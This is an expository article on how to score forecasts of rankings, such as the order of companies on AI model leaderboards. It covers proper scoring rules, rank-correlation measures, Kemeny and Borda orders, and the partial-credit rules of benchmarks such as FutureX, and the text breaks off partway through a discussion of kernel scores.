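# Scoring Forecasts of Rankings, from AI Leaderboards to Races Between Developers

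## What a forecast of a ranking says, and what a good score must do

A ranking forecast predicts the order in which several competitors will finish. People make such forecasts about elections, horse races, football leagues and the public leaderboards that rank rival companies' AI models. Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what happened and expressing the result as a number, to distinguish good forecasters from poor ones. The methods for scoring forecasts of yes-or-no events are old and well understood. Rankings are harder to score because a forecast can be partly right, and because forecasters can state their views in several forms that carry very different amounts of information.

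A forecaster might predict which company's model will rank first on a public leaderboard at the end of 2026, and which company will rank second. Polymarket, a prediction market where users trade contracts about future events, has a question about first place. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026*, the winner is the company that owns the highest-ranked model on the text leaderboard of Arena (the terms still use its older name, Chatbot Arena) at noon Eastern time on December 31, 2026. If two models tie on rank, the higher unrounded score decides, and if they still tie, the alphabetical order of the company names does. Second place needs a separate question, such as the one recorded in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has second best AI model end of June*.

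Arena builds its leaderboard from votes in which users compare answers from two models and choose the better one. It uses a statistical model to estimate each competitor's strength from those votes. Scores near the top are close. Among the models that Arena lists as the best performers for their price, the top four score 1506, 1505, 1500 and 1493. The field also keeps changing. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) has five entries for models joining the text leaderboard between October 1 and October 26 alone. In May, Arena also began to count votes from a new source and corrected its calculation for two biases in them. On the capabilities index that the research group Epoch AI maintains, GPT-4 stayed on top for roughly a year after March 2023, but the next-longest lead lasted only a little over three months. Nobody can be certain of the year-end order, so an honest forecast has to include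 probabilities.

### The forms an answer can take

An ordering is a complete list of the competitors from first to last. With n competitors there are n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), or 6 for three competitors and 3,628,800 for ten. An ordering of companies also needs a rule for companies with several strong models. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI held four of the first six places on the coding table of LiveBench, another public leaderboard, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (商傳媒, 2026). The simplest rule counts each company once, at the place of its best model.

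The simplest forecast of a ranking names only the winner, such as Google. A point forecast gives one complete ordering, such as Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, without probabilities, so a forecaster who is nearly sure and one who is guessing may submit the same list.

Winner probabilities express confidence, but only about first place. In mid-October 2026, 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, reported Polymarket's figures for the best AI model at the end of that month: Google 70%, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI below 1%. These figures do not establish that Anthropic was the expected runner-up, because 23% is its chance of finishing first. A company with almost no chance of first place can still be a strong candidate for second.

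Winner probabilities must also cover every possible winner. Kalshi, another prediction market, has contracts on nine companies that could top LiveBench's coding table on December 31, 2026. If a company outside the nine comes first, all nine contracts become worthless. 商傳媒 reported that a panel of eight experts put the chance of that at 9.5%. A forecaster who spread 100% over the nine listed companies would give that outcome no probability.

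A pairwise probability is the probability that one named competitor finishes ahead of another. A rank table gives the probability of each competitor finishing in each position. It has one column per competitor and one row per position, and every row and column adds up to 1. The most detailed forecast assigns a probability to each of the n! possible orderings of n competitors. The table below shows how many probabilities a forecaster has to supply in each form before the rest can be found by addition and subtraction.

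| Form of forecast | Three competitors | Ten competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Named winner | none, one name | none, one name |
| Point forecast | none, one ordering | none, one ordering |
| Winner probabilities | 2 | 9 |
| Pairwise probabilities | 3 | 45 |
| Rank table | 4 | 81 |
| Probabilities for all orderings | 5 | 3,628,799 |

Not every form in the table determines the ones above it. A full set of probabilities over orderings does, but pairwise probabilities do not in general determine anyone's chance of coming first, and a rank table does not determine the pairwise probabilities. Ten competitors can finish in about 3.6 million orders, so a forecaster who wants the full distribution needs a model to generate it. One example is the Plackett-Luce model, which gives each competitor a strength and fills the places one by one.

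### One belief in every form

Suppose three laboratories, A, B and C, compete for the top of a leaderboard, and a forecaster holds the following belief about the final order. "ABC" means that A finishes first, B second and C third.

| Ordering | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

Adding some of these six numbers gives every other form of forecast. A comes first in ABC and ACB, so A's probability of winning is 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40. In the same way, B's is 0.02 + 0.22 = 0.24 and C's is 0.09 + 0.27 = 0.36.

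The pairwise probability that one laboratory beats another is the sum of the probabilities of all orderings that place it anywhere ahead of the other. B is ahead of C in ABC, BAC and BCA, so the probability is 0.28 + 0.02 + 0.22 = 0.52. B is ahead of A in BAC, BCA and CBA, with probability 0.51, and C is ahead of A in BCA, CAB and CBA, with probability 0.58.

Each cell of the rank table is one such sum. For instance, A is second only in BAC and CAB, so the probability that A is second is 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11.

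| Position | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Second | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Third | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

In this forecast, A either leads or comes last. That might be a reasonable view of a laboratory whose year depends on one large training run, since A would lead if the run worked and fall behind both rivals if it failed. B is likely to come second and has the smallest chance of winning, yet it is the only laboratory that is more likely than not to finish ahead of each of its rivals, taken one at a time. The forecast's "favourite" is therefore A or B, depending on whether the question is about finishing first or about beating each rival separately.

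A rank table does not determine the probability that one laboratory finishes ahead of another. If we take the same belief, add 0.02 to the probabilities of ABC, BCA and CAB, and subtract 0.02 from each of the other three, the rank table does not change, because each laboratory gains 0.02 in each position and loses 0.02 there. But the probability that B finishes ahead of C rises from 0.52 to 0.54.

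### What makes a score a good one

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the outcome into a number. The two main rules in practice are the log score and the Brier score. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. The forecasting site Metaculus evaluates its users with a logarithmic score, and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Some authors write scores so that higher is better, but most recent work treats a score as a loss, so that lower is better, as in both formulas above.

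Kalshi's LiveBench question illustrates the two rules. In late August 2026, a contract on Anthropic cost close to 60 cents, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.60, while the expert panel's median was 0.35. For simplicity, the scores here treat the question as having only two outcomes, that Anthropic leads or that it does not. If it leads, the log score is 0.51 for the market and 1.05 for the panel, and the Brier scores are 0.32 and 0.85. If it does not, the panel scores better under both rules, with a log score of 0.43 against the market's 0.92 and a Brier score of 0.25 against 0.72. One outcome proves little about either forecaster, so forecasters are compared by their average scores over many questions.

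Many other formulas also reward high probabilities on the right answer, but some of them encourage forecasters to exaggerate. One example is a loss of 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the actual winner. If the forecaster above honestly reports winner probabilities of 0.40 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.36 for C, the expected loss is 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.24 × 0.76 + 0.36 × 0.64, or about 0.65. If the forecaster instead claims to be certain of A, the loss is 0 with probability 0.40 and 1 with probability 0.60, so the expected loss falls to 0.60. Under the Brier score, the honest report also has an expected loss of about 0.65, but the false claim of certainty has an expected loss of 1.20.

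A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For an event with two outcomes, one line shows that the Brier score is strictly proper. Let q be the forecaster's belief and p the report. With two outcomes the two squared differences are equal, so it is enough to keep one of them, and its expected value is

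q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report affects only the term (p − q)², which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. For the log score, the expected penalty for reporting probabilities p instead of the believed probabilities q is the sum of q ln(q/p) over the outcomes, which is also zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", I. J. Good with the logarithmic score in 1952, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety in 1956.

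All of this also holds for more than two outcomes. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) gives the definitions for any finite set of outcomes and stresses that, in practice, strictness means forecasters who misreport must expect a worse score. The six orderings of A, B and C are a finite set, as are the 3,628,800 orderings of ten competitors. In principle, then, the theory of scoring applies to rankings unchanged, and the remaining difficulties are the size of the set and the choice among proper rules.

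That choice matters because real forecasters do not have the true probabilities. Under a proper score the true probabilities win in the long run, but *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) warns that proper scores will often disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better. More data does not resolve the disagreement. Suppose that a laboratory's chance of finishing first is 10%, and that one forecaster says 1% and another says 20%. By the formula just given, the expected Brier penalty for the error is 0.0081 for the forecaster at 1% and 0.0100 for the forecaster at 20%, so the Brier score favours the first. The log penalties are 0.144 and 0.037. The log score favours the second by a wide margin because it heavily penalises a near-zero probability when the event occurs. Whoever picks the rule has to decide which of these errors is worse.

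### What a score elicits

A score elicits whatever report has the best expected score, even if the organiser wanted a different one. A strictly proper rule elicits the forecaster's full set of probabilities. A score for a simpler answer can elicit only a summary of the forecaster's belief, and small changes in the formula can change which summary it elicits. If the forecaster above must name one laboratory, with a loss of 0 if it wins and 1 if it does not, the best answer is A, with an expected loss of 0.60, compared with 0.64 for C and 0.76 for B. If the loss is instead the named laboratory's finishing position, the same belief makes C the best answer, because the expected positions are 2.09 for A, 1.97 for B and 1.94 for C.

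A score can rank skilful forecasts below ignorant ones if it does not fit the quantity that forecasters report. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, describes simulations by Tilmann Gneiting in which this happened, with skilful forecasts ranking below an ignorant forecast of no change. The paper calls a score consistent for a quantity when the true value of that quantity always has the best expected score. For some quantities no fitting score exists. Ziegel's main example is expected shortfall, a measure of a bank's average loss in its worst cases. Before collecting forecasts of a ranking, an organiser should therefore check that some score elicits the information they want, and that the score in use does so.

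### Three meanings of "only the top counts"

Questions about AI rankings mostly concern first place, and the complaint that "only the top counts" can refer to different problems. In Polymarket's year-end question, only the top of the ranking itself counts. A trader earns nothing for correctly predicting which companies finish second, third and fourth, and the forecaster with the belief about A, B and C could report only three numbers from a much richer view.

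Forecasting contests often pay only the entrant with the best score. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting what they believe. But an entrant who has to beat everyone else wants the best chance of an exceptional score, and may do better by reporting something they don't believe.

Companies on a leaderboard want first place because it brings them publicity and customers, whether or not anyone forecasts the ranking. A developer may tune a model to the voters who decide the ranking, or choose what to submit and when. Either can change the order that forecasters have to predict, however well their scoring rule works.

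## Scoring a single predicted order: Kendall, Spearman and exact match

An organiser who wants to know more than the winner can ask each forecaster for a single complete ordering. The score for this point forecast measures how close the predicted order is to the final one. Common measures are exact match, Kendall's tau, Spearman's rho and the footrule. They define closeness differently, so the same forecaster can have reason to submit different lists depending on which measure is used.

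### Measuring how close two orders are

Exact match scores a forecast 1 if the predicted order is identical to the final one and 0 otherwise. If a forecaster predicts ABC and the laboratories finish ACB, the score is 0, just as it would be if they finished CBA.

Kendall's distance is the number of pairs of competitors that the two lists put in opposite order. Suppose the forecast is ABC and the final order is CAB. Both lists have A ahead of B, but they disagree about A and C and about B and C, so the distance is 2. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, describes the same number as a count of swaps between neighbours. In this case C has to move up past B and then past A. Kendall's tau turns the count into an agreement measure that runs from −1 for exact reverses to 1 for identical lists. If s pairs stand in the same order in both lists and d pairs in opposite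 order, then

τ = (s − d) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Three competitors form three pairs, so here τ = (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33.

Spearman's rho uses positions instead of pairs. For each competitor, take the difference between the predicted and the actual position, square it, and add up the squares to get S. Then

ρ = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)).

If the forecast is ABC and the final order is CAB, A and B are each one place off and C is two places off. S is therefore 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Like tau, rho runs from −1 to 1.

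The footrule adds up the same differences without squaring them, which gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. It is a loss, so lower is better. The table shows all the measures for the forecast ABC.

| Final order | Exact match | Kendall's distance | Tau | Rho | Footrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ACB or BAC | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2 |
| BCA or CAB | 0 | 2 | −0.33 | −0.50 | 4 |
| CBA | 0 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 4 |

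With three competitors, the footrule gives the same score to a complete reversal and to an order such as BCA, in which the predicted winner came last and the other two each moved up one place. The effect of squaring is clearer in longer lists. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier (2012), in *ECAI 2012 Tutorial on Preference Learning*, compare two orders of five items in which one item is three places off, one is two places off, one is one place off and two are in the right place. The footrule is 6 and the sum of squares is 14, so ρ = 0.30. The largest error accounts for half of the footrule but 9/14 of the sum of squares.

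None of these measures penalizes a mistake about first place more than the same mistake about last place, although *Preference rules for label ranking* (2019) mentions weighted versions of rank correlation that do.

### The best answer under each measure

Under exact match, the expected score of an ordering is the forecaster's probability that it is correct. The forecaster with the belief about A, B and C should therefore submit the most probable ordering, which is ABC at 0.28, ahead of CBA at 0.27.

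Under Kendall's tau, the forecaster should submit the ordering with the fewest expected pairwise disagreements. Each pair adds the probability that the two competitors finish in the opposite order. BCA is the best of the six orderings. Its probabilities are 0.48 for C ahead of B, 0.49 for A ahead of B and 0.42 for A ahead of C, which add up to 1.39 expected disagreements out of three. Its expected tau is therefore 1 − 2 × 1.39/3, or about 0.073. CBA has 1.43 expected disagreements and an expected tau of about 0.047.

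This best ordering is the Kemeny order. John Kemeny proposed it in 1959 as a way to combine several rankings into one by choosing the ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance to all of them. The same calculation works for a single forecaster's belief if we treat its probabilities as shares of voters, with 28% ranking the laboratories ABC, 12% ranking them ACB, and so on.

In the running example the Kemeny order is easy to find because the pairwise favourites are consistent. B is more likely than not to beat both C and A, and C is more likely than not to beat A. The altered belief from the previous section adds 0.02 to each of ABC, BCA and CAB and subtracts 0.02 from each of the other three orderings. Under that belief, A is ahead of B with probability 0.51, B is ahead of C with probability 0.54, and C is ahead of A with probability 0.60. No order can match all three of these preferences.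 The Kemeny order is still BCA, which contradicts only the narrowest preference, A over B, and has 1.37 expected disagreements.

With many competitors, such cycles can overlap, and resolving one may make another worse. Finding the Kemeny order is then NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of competitors. Researchers have known this about the general problem since 1989, but the case of three input rankings, raised in a 2001 paper, stayed open until 2026. In July of that year, Peters proved that three rankings are enough to make the problem NP-hard, using a construction found by OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) independently proves the same result. The three rankings could be a forecaster's three equally likely scenarios for the final order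 of a long leaderboard, so the best prediction can be hard to compute even when the forecaster's belief is very simple.

Madarasi also notes that the difficulty disappears if more than two thirds of the rankings agree on the order of every pair, because the majority preferences then form the unique Kemeny order. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three links in a cycle such as A over B, B over C, C over A, so the probabilities of the three links add up to at most 2 and cannot all be above two thirds. A forecaster who is more than two-thirds sure of the order of every pair therefore never has a cycle in their preferences. Short lists are also manageable, since a computer can check every ordering of ten competitors.

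Spearman's rho has a much simpler best answer, the order of the mean ranks, often called the Borda order. The sum of squared differences between predicted positions r and actual positions R equals 2(K − Σ rR), where K is 1² + 2² + … + n², or 14 for three competitors. The forecaster does not know the actual positions but can replace each with its expected value, the mean rank. The expected loss is then smallest when the sum of predicted position times mean rank is largest, which happens when the competitors are placed in order from lowest mean rank to highest.

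In the running example, C has the lowest mean rank and A the highest, so the best answer is CBA. Its sum is 1 × 1.94 + 2 × 1.97 + 3 × 2.09 = 12.15, which gives an expected squared loss of 3.70 and an expected rho of 0.075, compared with 0.06 for BCA.

Crispino, Mollica and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance*, found that other researchers had overlooked this shortcut when fitting a related statistical model. Some existing software searched every possible ordering and could handle at most 11 items, although sorting the average ranks would have given the same answer. Pairwise probabilities are also enough to find the Borda order. A competitor's mean rank is n minus the sum of its probabilities of beating each rival, so C's is 3 − (0.58 + 0.48) = 1.94. Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and Cheng use this sum, a form of weighted voting,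 to turn pairwise predictions into a ranking, and show that it gives the best expected Spearman correlation. Other measures require different procedures on the same predictions.

For the footrule, the forecaster needs the rank table. The expected error of placing a competitor in a given position is the average number of places by which that prediction will be wrong. Putting B second, for instance, is one place off whenever B finishes first or third, so its expected error is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45.

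| Predicted position | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Second | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Third | 0.91 | 1.03 | 1.06 |

All three laboratories have their lowest penalty in second place, but only one can go there, so the forecaster has to choose the order with the lowest total penalty. That order is C first, B second and A third, with a total of 0.94 + 0.45 + 0.91 = 2.30. The next best order, BCA, has a total of 2.54.

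A computer can easily solve an assignment problem of this kind, even when the list is long. *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) explains that a standard matching algorithm finds the best footrule order, while finding the best order under Kendall's distance is NP-hard. The matching method does not work for some weighted footrules. *A New Weighted Spearman's Footrule as A Measure of Distance between Rankings* (2012) notes that it fails for one earlier version and proposes another for which it works.

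### One belief, three best answers

The next table gives the expected result of each list that the forecaster could submit. The best value in each column is in bold.

| Submitted list | Exact match | Tau | Rho | Footrule (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | **0.28** | −0.047 | −0.075 | 2.60 |
| ACB | 0.12 | −0.073 | −0.060 | 2.78 |
| BAC | 0.02 | −0.033 | −0.015 | 2.92 |
| BCA | 0.22 | **0.073** | 0.060 | 2.54 |
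| CAB | 0.09 | 0.033 | 0.015 | 2.86 |
| CBA | 0.27 | 0.047 | **0.075** | **2.30** |

An honest forecaster would answer ABC under exact match, BCA under Kendall's tau, and CBA, the reverse of ABC, under Spearman's rho and the footrule.

The forecaster's belief is the same throughout, and the best order changes because the measures score different things. Something similar happens with forecasts of a single number. The best report is the median of the forecaster's distribution under absolute error and the mean under squared error. In a lopsided distribution the two can be far apart, but a forecaster who reports each under its own loss is still consistent.

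ABC is the most likely order, with a probability of 0.28. The two orders one swap of neighbours away from it, ACB and BAC, have a combined probability of only 0.14, while the two that are one swap from CBA have 0.31. Exact match gives no credit for being close, so the expected score for predicting ABC is just its own probability, 0.28. Measures with partial credit also count nearby orders, and CBA and the two orders one swap from it have a combined probability of 0.58.

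BCA and CBA differ only in whether B or C goes first. B finishes ahead of C with probability 0.52. Kendall's distance depends on which of the two finishes ahead but not by how much, so BCA has the lower expected distance. But C finishes two places ahead of B with probability 0.09, while B finishes two places ahead of C with probability only 0.02. This gives C the better mean rank, so CBA has the higher expected Spearman's rho.

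An organiser should therefore announce the measure before collecting forecasts. A forecaster who expected exact match and submitted ABC would have chosen the list with the lowest expected rho of the six. If the organiser later published a ranking of forecasters by rho, this person would look worse than someone guessing at random, whose expected rho is 0.

### Ties and incomplete lists

Competitors sometimes tie in the final order, particularly on leaderboards that round their scores or group models whose scores are too close to separate. Kendall's tau has two main versions, which treat ties differently. In tau-a, a tied pair counts as neither agreement nor disagreement but stays in the denominator. If A finishes first and B and C tie for second, the forecast ABC has two pairs right, none wrong and one tied, so tau-a is 2/3, or 0.67, which is the highest score any forecast can get on that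 question.

Tau-b adjusts the denominator for ties. If N is the number of pairs, t₁ the number tied in the forecast and t₂ the number tied in the final order, then

tau-b = (s − d) / √((N − t₁)(N − t₂)).

For the same forecast, tau-b is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. A forecaster who correctly predicted the tie between B and C would get 2/√(2 × 2) = 1. If every forecast is a strict ordering, tau-a and tau-b rank forecasters identically on any single question and differ only in how much a question with ties adds to the average.

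Tau-b can reward forecasters for submitting ties. Suppose the forecaster in the running example puts B and C together in first place and A behind them, and the final order has no ties. The expected tau-b is 0.0735, slightly higher than the 0.0733 for BCA, the best strict list. Tying B and C gives up a small expected gain in the numerator but also shrinks the denominator, which slightly raises the score overall. Under tau-a the same forecast has an expected score of only 0.06. An organiser who wants a complete ordering should therefore either forbid ties in forecasts or use tau-a.

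Lists are often incomplete. A leaderboard may publish only its top ten places, or a question may ask only for the top five. One solution is to treat every unlisted competitor as tied behind the listed ones and use a version of tau that allows ties. *How to aggregate Top-lists* (2018) instead adapts the footrule, adding a penalty only when a competitor finishes higher than predicted. A competitor missing from the published list has no known position and adds nothing directly, but a forecaster who ranks it too high pushes others down, and they do add to the penalty. For complete lists the total penalty is half the footrule, because the total number of places gained equals the total lost. For CBA in the running example it is 1.15. The best list under this penalty is still the solution of an assignment problem, and its expected number of pairwise disagreements is at most twice the minimum.

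### What a single list leaves out

The main objection to point forecasts is that they hide the forecaster's confidence. Suppose a second forecaster gives ABC a probability of 0.95. Under exact match, both forecasters submit ABC and get the same score whatever happens, so the second is never penalised for unjustified certainty. A score for probabilities would give them different scores after a single question.

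The loss of information also makes the scores noisy. If the running belief is correct, BCA has a higher expected tau than CBA, but the two lists differ only in the order of B and C, and B beats C 52% of the time. It would take roughly 2,500 independent questions like this for the average difference between their scores to reach twice its standard error.

Point forecasts have practical advantages. A ranked list is quick to write, even for ten competitors. Forecasters who have never worked with probabilities can take part, and an organiser can also score rankings that journalists or analysts published without any contest in mind. The score is easy to explain, since a tau of 0.33 among three laboratories means that the forecast ordered two of the three pairs correctly. These advantages matter most when comparing many forecasters over many questions. For someone who has to act on one forecast,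 such as a company choosing which laboratory to depend on, the probabilities that a ranked list omits are usually more important than the list.

### Scores and orders in EvalCast

If a forecaster predicts a benchmark score for each of several competitors, sorting the scores gives a predicted ranking. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts of both scores and rankings using EvalCast, a collection of 2,290 benchmark results from research papers. They gave language models a written description of a benchmark, without its name or any results, and asked them to predict the score, from 0 to 100, that GPT-4 or GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, had achieved on it.

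The predicted scores were not very accurate. GPT-5, the best of the forecasting models, had a mean absolute error of 14.8 points on results published in 2025, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the average. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, had an error of 19.6. Park and colleagues also measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of results that the predicted scores put in the right order. The two results in each pair had the same paper, dataset, model and prompting method, and differed only in which part of the dataset the model had to answer. GPT-5 beat Qwen3-32B by only four to five points in absolute error, but by nearly 20 percentage points in pairwise accuracy.

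Absolute error and pairwise accuracy can give different results because an equal error for every competitor raises absolute error but leaves their order unchanged. Suppose that A, B and C actually score 80, 78 and 70. A forecast of 65, 63 and 55 is 15 points too low for each of them but gets every pair right. A forecast of 79, 80 and 70 is wrong by one point on average but reverses A and B, so its pairwise accuracy is 67%. For a complete list without ties, pairwise accuracy is (τ + 1)/2, a rescaling of Kendall's tau (τ).

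In EvalCast's matched pairs, if a forecaster misjudges how hard a paper's dataset is overall, the error moves both predictions in the same direction and drops out of the comparison. The result may not carry over to rival companies on a leaderboard, because EvalCast's pairs are parts of one benchmark for one fixed model, whereas rival models can each be misjudged for their own reasons. GPT-5's pairwise accuracy also rose with the actual gap between the two results. Near the top of Arena's leaderboard, neighbouring models can be a single point apart, so their order is hard to predict.

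### Partial credit in FutureX

FutureX, a live benchmark for AI forecasting systems, does ask for ordered lists. It poses questions about coming events, such as which films will be in the top ten of a ticketing site on a given day, and scores the answers after the events. The questions have four levels of difficulty, and the ordered lists are in levels 3 and 4. Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse by Reasoning*, used the benchmark's own scoring function unchanged and describe it as follows. A list of k entries scores 1 if every entry is correct and in the correct place. Otherwise it scores

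0.8 × (number of correct entries) / k,

where an entry is correct if it appears anywhere in the true list. Levels 3 and 4 carry 30% and 40% of the overall score.

Order therefore earns credit only if the whole list is right. A forecaster who names the correct ten films in reverse order scores 0.8, while one who places the first nine films correctly but names the wrong tenth film scores 0.72. If a question asked for a complete ordering of three known laboratories, every wrong order would score 0.8, because all three names would be correct.

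The expected score is 0.8 times the average probability that a listed competitor makes the top k, plus 0.2 times the probability that the list is exactly right. For a long list, the chance of an exact match is tiny, so the formula mostly rewards listing the k competitors most likely to make the top k, in almost any order. The running example shows the effect even on a list of two. Under exact match, the best prediction of the top two is A then B, with probability 0.28. But A finishes in the top two with probability only 0.51, against 0.79 for B and 0.70 for C. Under the FutureX formula, the expected score is 0.65 for C then B, 0.64 for B then C, and 0.58 for A then B.

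Chetlapalli and colleagues also used the formula to combine answers from several models. For each ranking question, they chose the submitted list that was most similar on average to the other models' lists. This is the same calculation as finding one forecaster's best answer, with the models' lists in place of the possible final orders, except that only submitted lists can be chosen. Because the formula gives more weight to names than to order, the combined answer favours names on which the models agree and largely ignores the order in which they list them.

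Some reported FutureX results do not use this formula, and some leave out the ranking questions. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, say they follow the official protocol, but for levels 3 and 4 they describe a language model that judges each answer correct, partially correct or wrong. That judge may score the right names in the wrong order quite differently from the published rule. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, report September 2026 results only for levels 1 and 2, which have no ordered lists, and use Brier scores for probability forecasts on two other benchmarks. Before comparing two systems' FutureX scores, a reader has to check that both include rankings and use the same rule for partial credit.

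## Proper scoring rules for probabilities over whole orderings

A forecaster who gives a probability to every possible ordering shows how confident they are, which a single ranked list does not. We can score such a forecast by treating each ordering as one possible outcome and applying the log and Brier scores as usual.

Suppose the final order is ABC, to which the forecaster in the running example gave a probability of 0.28. The log score is −ln 0.28 = 1.273 nats. The Brier score is (1 − 0.28)² plus the squares of the other five probabilities, or 0.663. A forecaster who gave each ordering a probability of 1/6 would score 1.792 and 0.833 whatever the result. If the forecaster in the running example reports their true beliefs, they expect a log score of 1.592 and a Brier score of 0.777 before the result is known.

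The log score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the ordering that occurred. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) explains that when there are more than two outcomes, no other proper rule has this property, except the log score rescaled or with a constant added. The Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the other orderings.

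On long lists the Brier score barely separates good forecasts from poor ones. Suppose an honest forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible orderings of ten competitors and gives none more than 0.001. The expected Brier score is then between 0.999 and 1, and a forecaster who considers all 3,628,800 orderings equally likely also scores almost exactly 1. The log score differs much more, at 15.1 for equal probabilities and 6.9 for a forecaster who gave 0.001 to the ordering that occurred.

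### Splitting the log score by place

The probability of an ordering is the probability of its winner, times the probability of its runner-up given that winner, and so on down the list. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. For ABC,

−ln 0.28 = −ln 0.40 − ln 0.70 = 0.916 + 0.357 = 1.273.

The forecaster gave A a 0.40 chance of winning and, if A won, gave B a 0.28/0.40 = 0.70 chance of coming second. The penalty is therefore 0.916 for the winner and 0.357 for the rest of the order. Third place adds nothing, because only C is left. If the final order had been BAC, the penalty would have been 1.427 for the winner and 2.485 for the rest, since the forecaster gave A only a 1 in 12 chance of coming second if B won.

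Starting at the bottom gives the same total. C finishes last with probability 0.30, for a penalty of 1.204, and A then beats B with probability 0.28/0.30, which adds 0.069. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) states the general property that the log score is the same whether a forecaster predicts two events in sequence or jointly. The Plackett-Luce likelihood splits in the same way.

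The Brier score lacks this property. For outcome ABC, it is 0.547 on the winner and 0.180 on the order of B and C given that A won. These add up to 0.727, but the score on the whole ordering is 0.663.

### Scoring partial results

The chain rule makes partial results easy to score. Suppose a leaderboard of ten competitors publishes only its top three. The other seven could be in any order, so the forecast's probability for the published top three is the sum of its probabilities for 5,040 full orderings. The log score of that probability equals the sum of the first three terms of the chain. If the organiser publishes the other places later, their terms are added to the earlier score.

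A tie can also be treated as a partial result. If A wins and B and C tie for second, the result is consistent with ABC and ACB, and the log score is 0.916. How the forecaster divided probability between those two orderings doesn't affect the score.

A score on the top three is strictly proper for the probabilities of the 720 possible ordered top threes, but it gives forecasters no reason to think carefully about places four to ten. Penalties also tend to be smaller when fewer places are scored. An organiser who averages over questions that score different numbers of places should therefore compare only forecasters who answered the same questions.

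### The complaint about near misses

Suppose one forecaster gives ABC a probability of 0.90, another gives BCA 0.90, and each gives the remaining five orderings 0.02. The final order is ACB. The first forecaster had the right winner and only the last two places the wrong way round, while the second had the exact reverse of the result. Both have a log score of 3.91 and a Brier score of 1.77, because both gave ACB 0.02, one other ordering 0.90, and the remaining four 0.02 each.

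The two rules treat orderings as unrelated categories. If a forecaster says ABC and the result is ACB, many people would call the forecast nearly right, and the Kendall distance between the two orderings is only 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score "sensitive to distance" if it gives credit for probability on values near the actual one. They consider this property particularly desirable when a forecast has several separate peaks, as the running forecast does at ABC and CBA. *Sensitivity to distance and baseline distributions in forecast evaluation* constructs families of rules that are sensitive to distance and still strictly proper, so organisers can give credit for near misses without rewarding forecasters for misreporting their probabilities.

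### Kernel scores

A kernel score starts from a distance between outcomes. Let y be the actual ordering, let X and X′ be two independent random draws from the forecast, and let h be the distance. The score is

S = E[h(X, y)] − ½ E[h(X, X′)],

where E is the average over the draws. The first term is the expected distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second is half the expected distance between two draws, which measures how spread out the forecast is.

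Without the second term, the score would reward overconfidence. With Kendall's distance, two draws from the forecaster in the running example are on average 1.486 pairwise disagreements apart. With the first term alone, an honest report would therefore have an expected loss of 1.486, while a false claim to be certain of BCA, the Kemeny order, would have 1.39. Subtracting half the spread lowers the honest report's expected loss to 0.743 and leaves the false claim's at 1.39, since a forecast of one ordering has no spread. Subtracting all of the spread would reward underconfidence. With two competitors, a forecaster who believed that one had a 90% chance of winning would then do best to report 70%.

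For a point forecast, the kernel score is the distance between the predicted list and the outcome. This puts lists and probability forecasts on the same scale, so an organiser can include an analyst's published ranking in a contest with forecasters who give probabilities.

Whether a kernel score is proper depends on the distance. For each ordering v, let a(v) be the reported probability minus the believed one. These differences add up to zero. The expected cost of misreporting is

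−½ Σ a(v) a(w) h(v, w),

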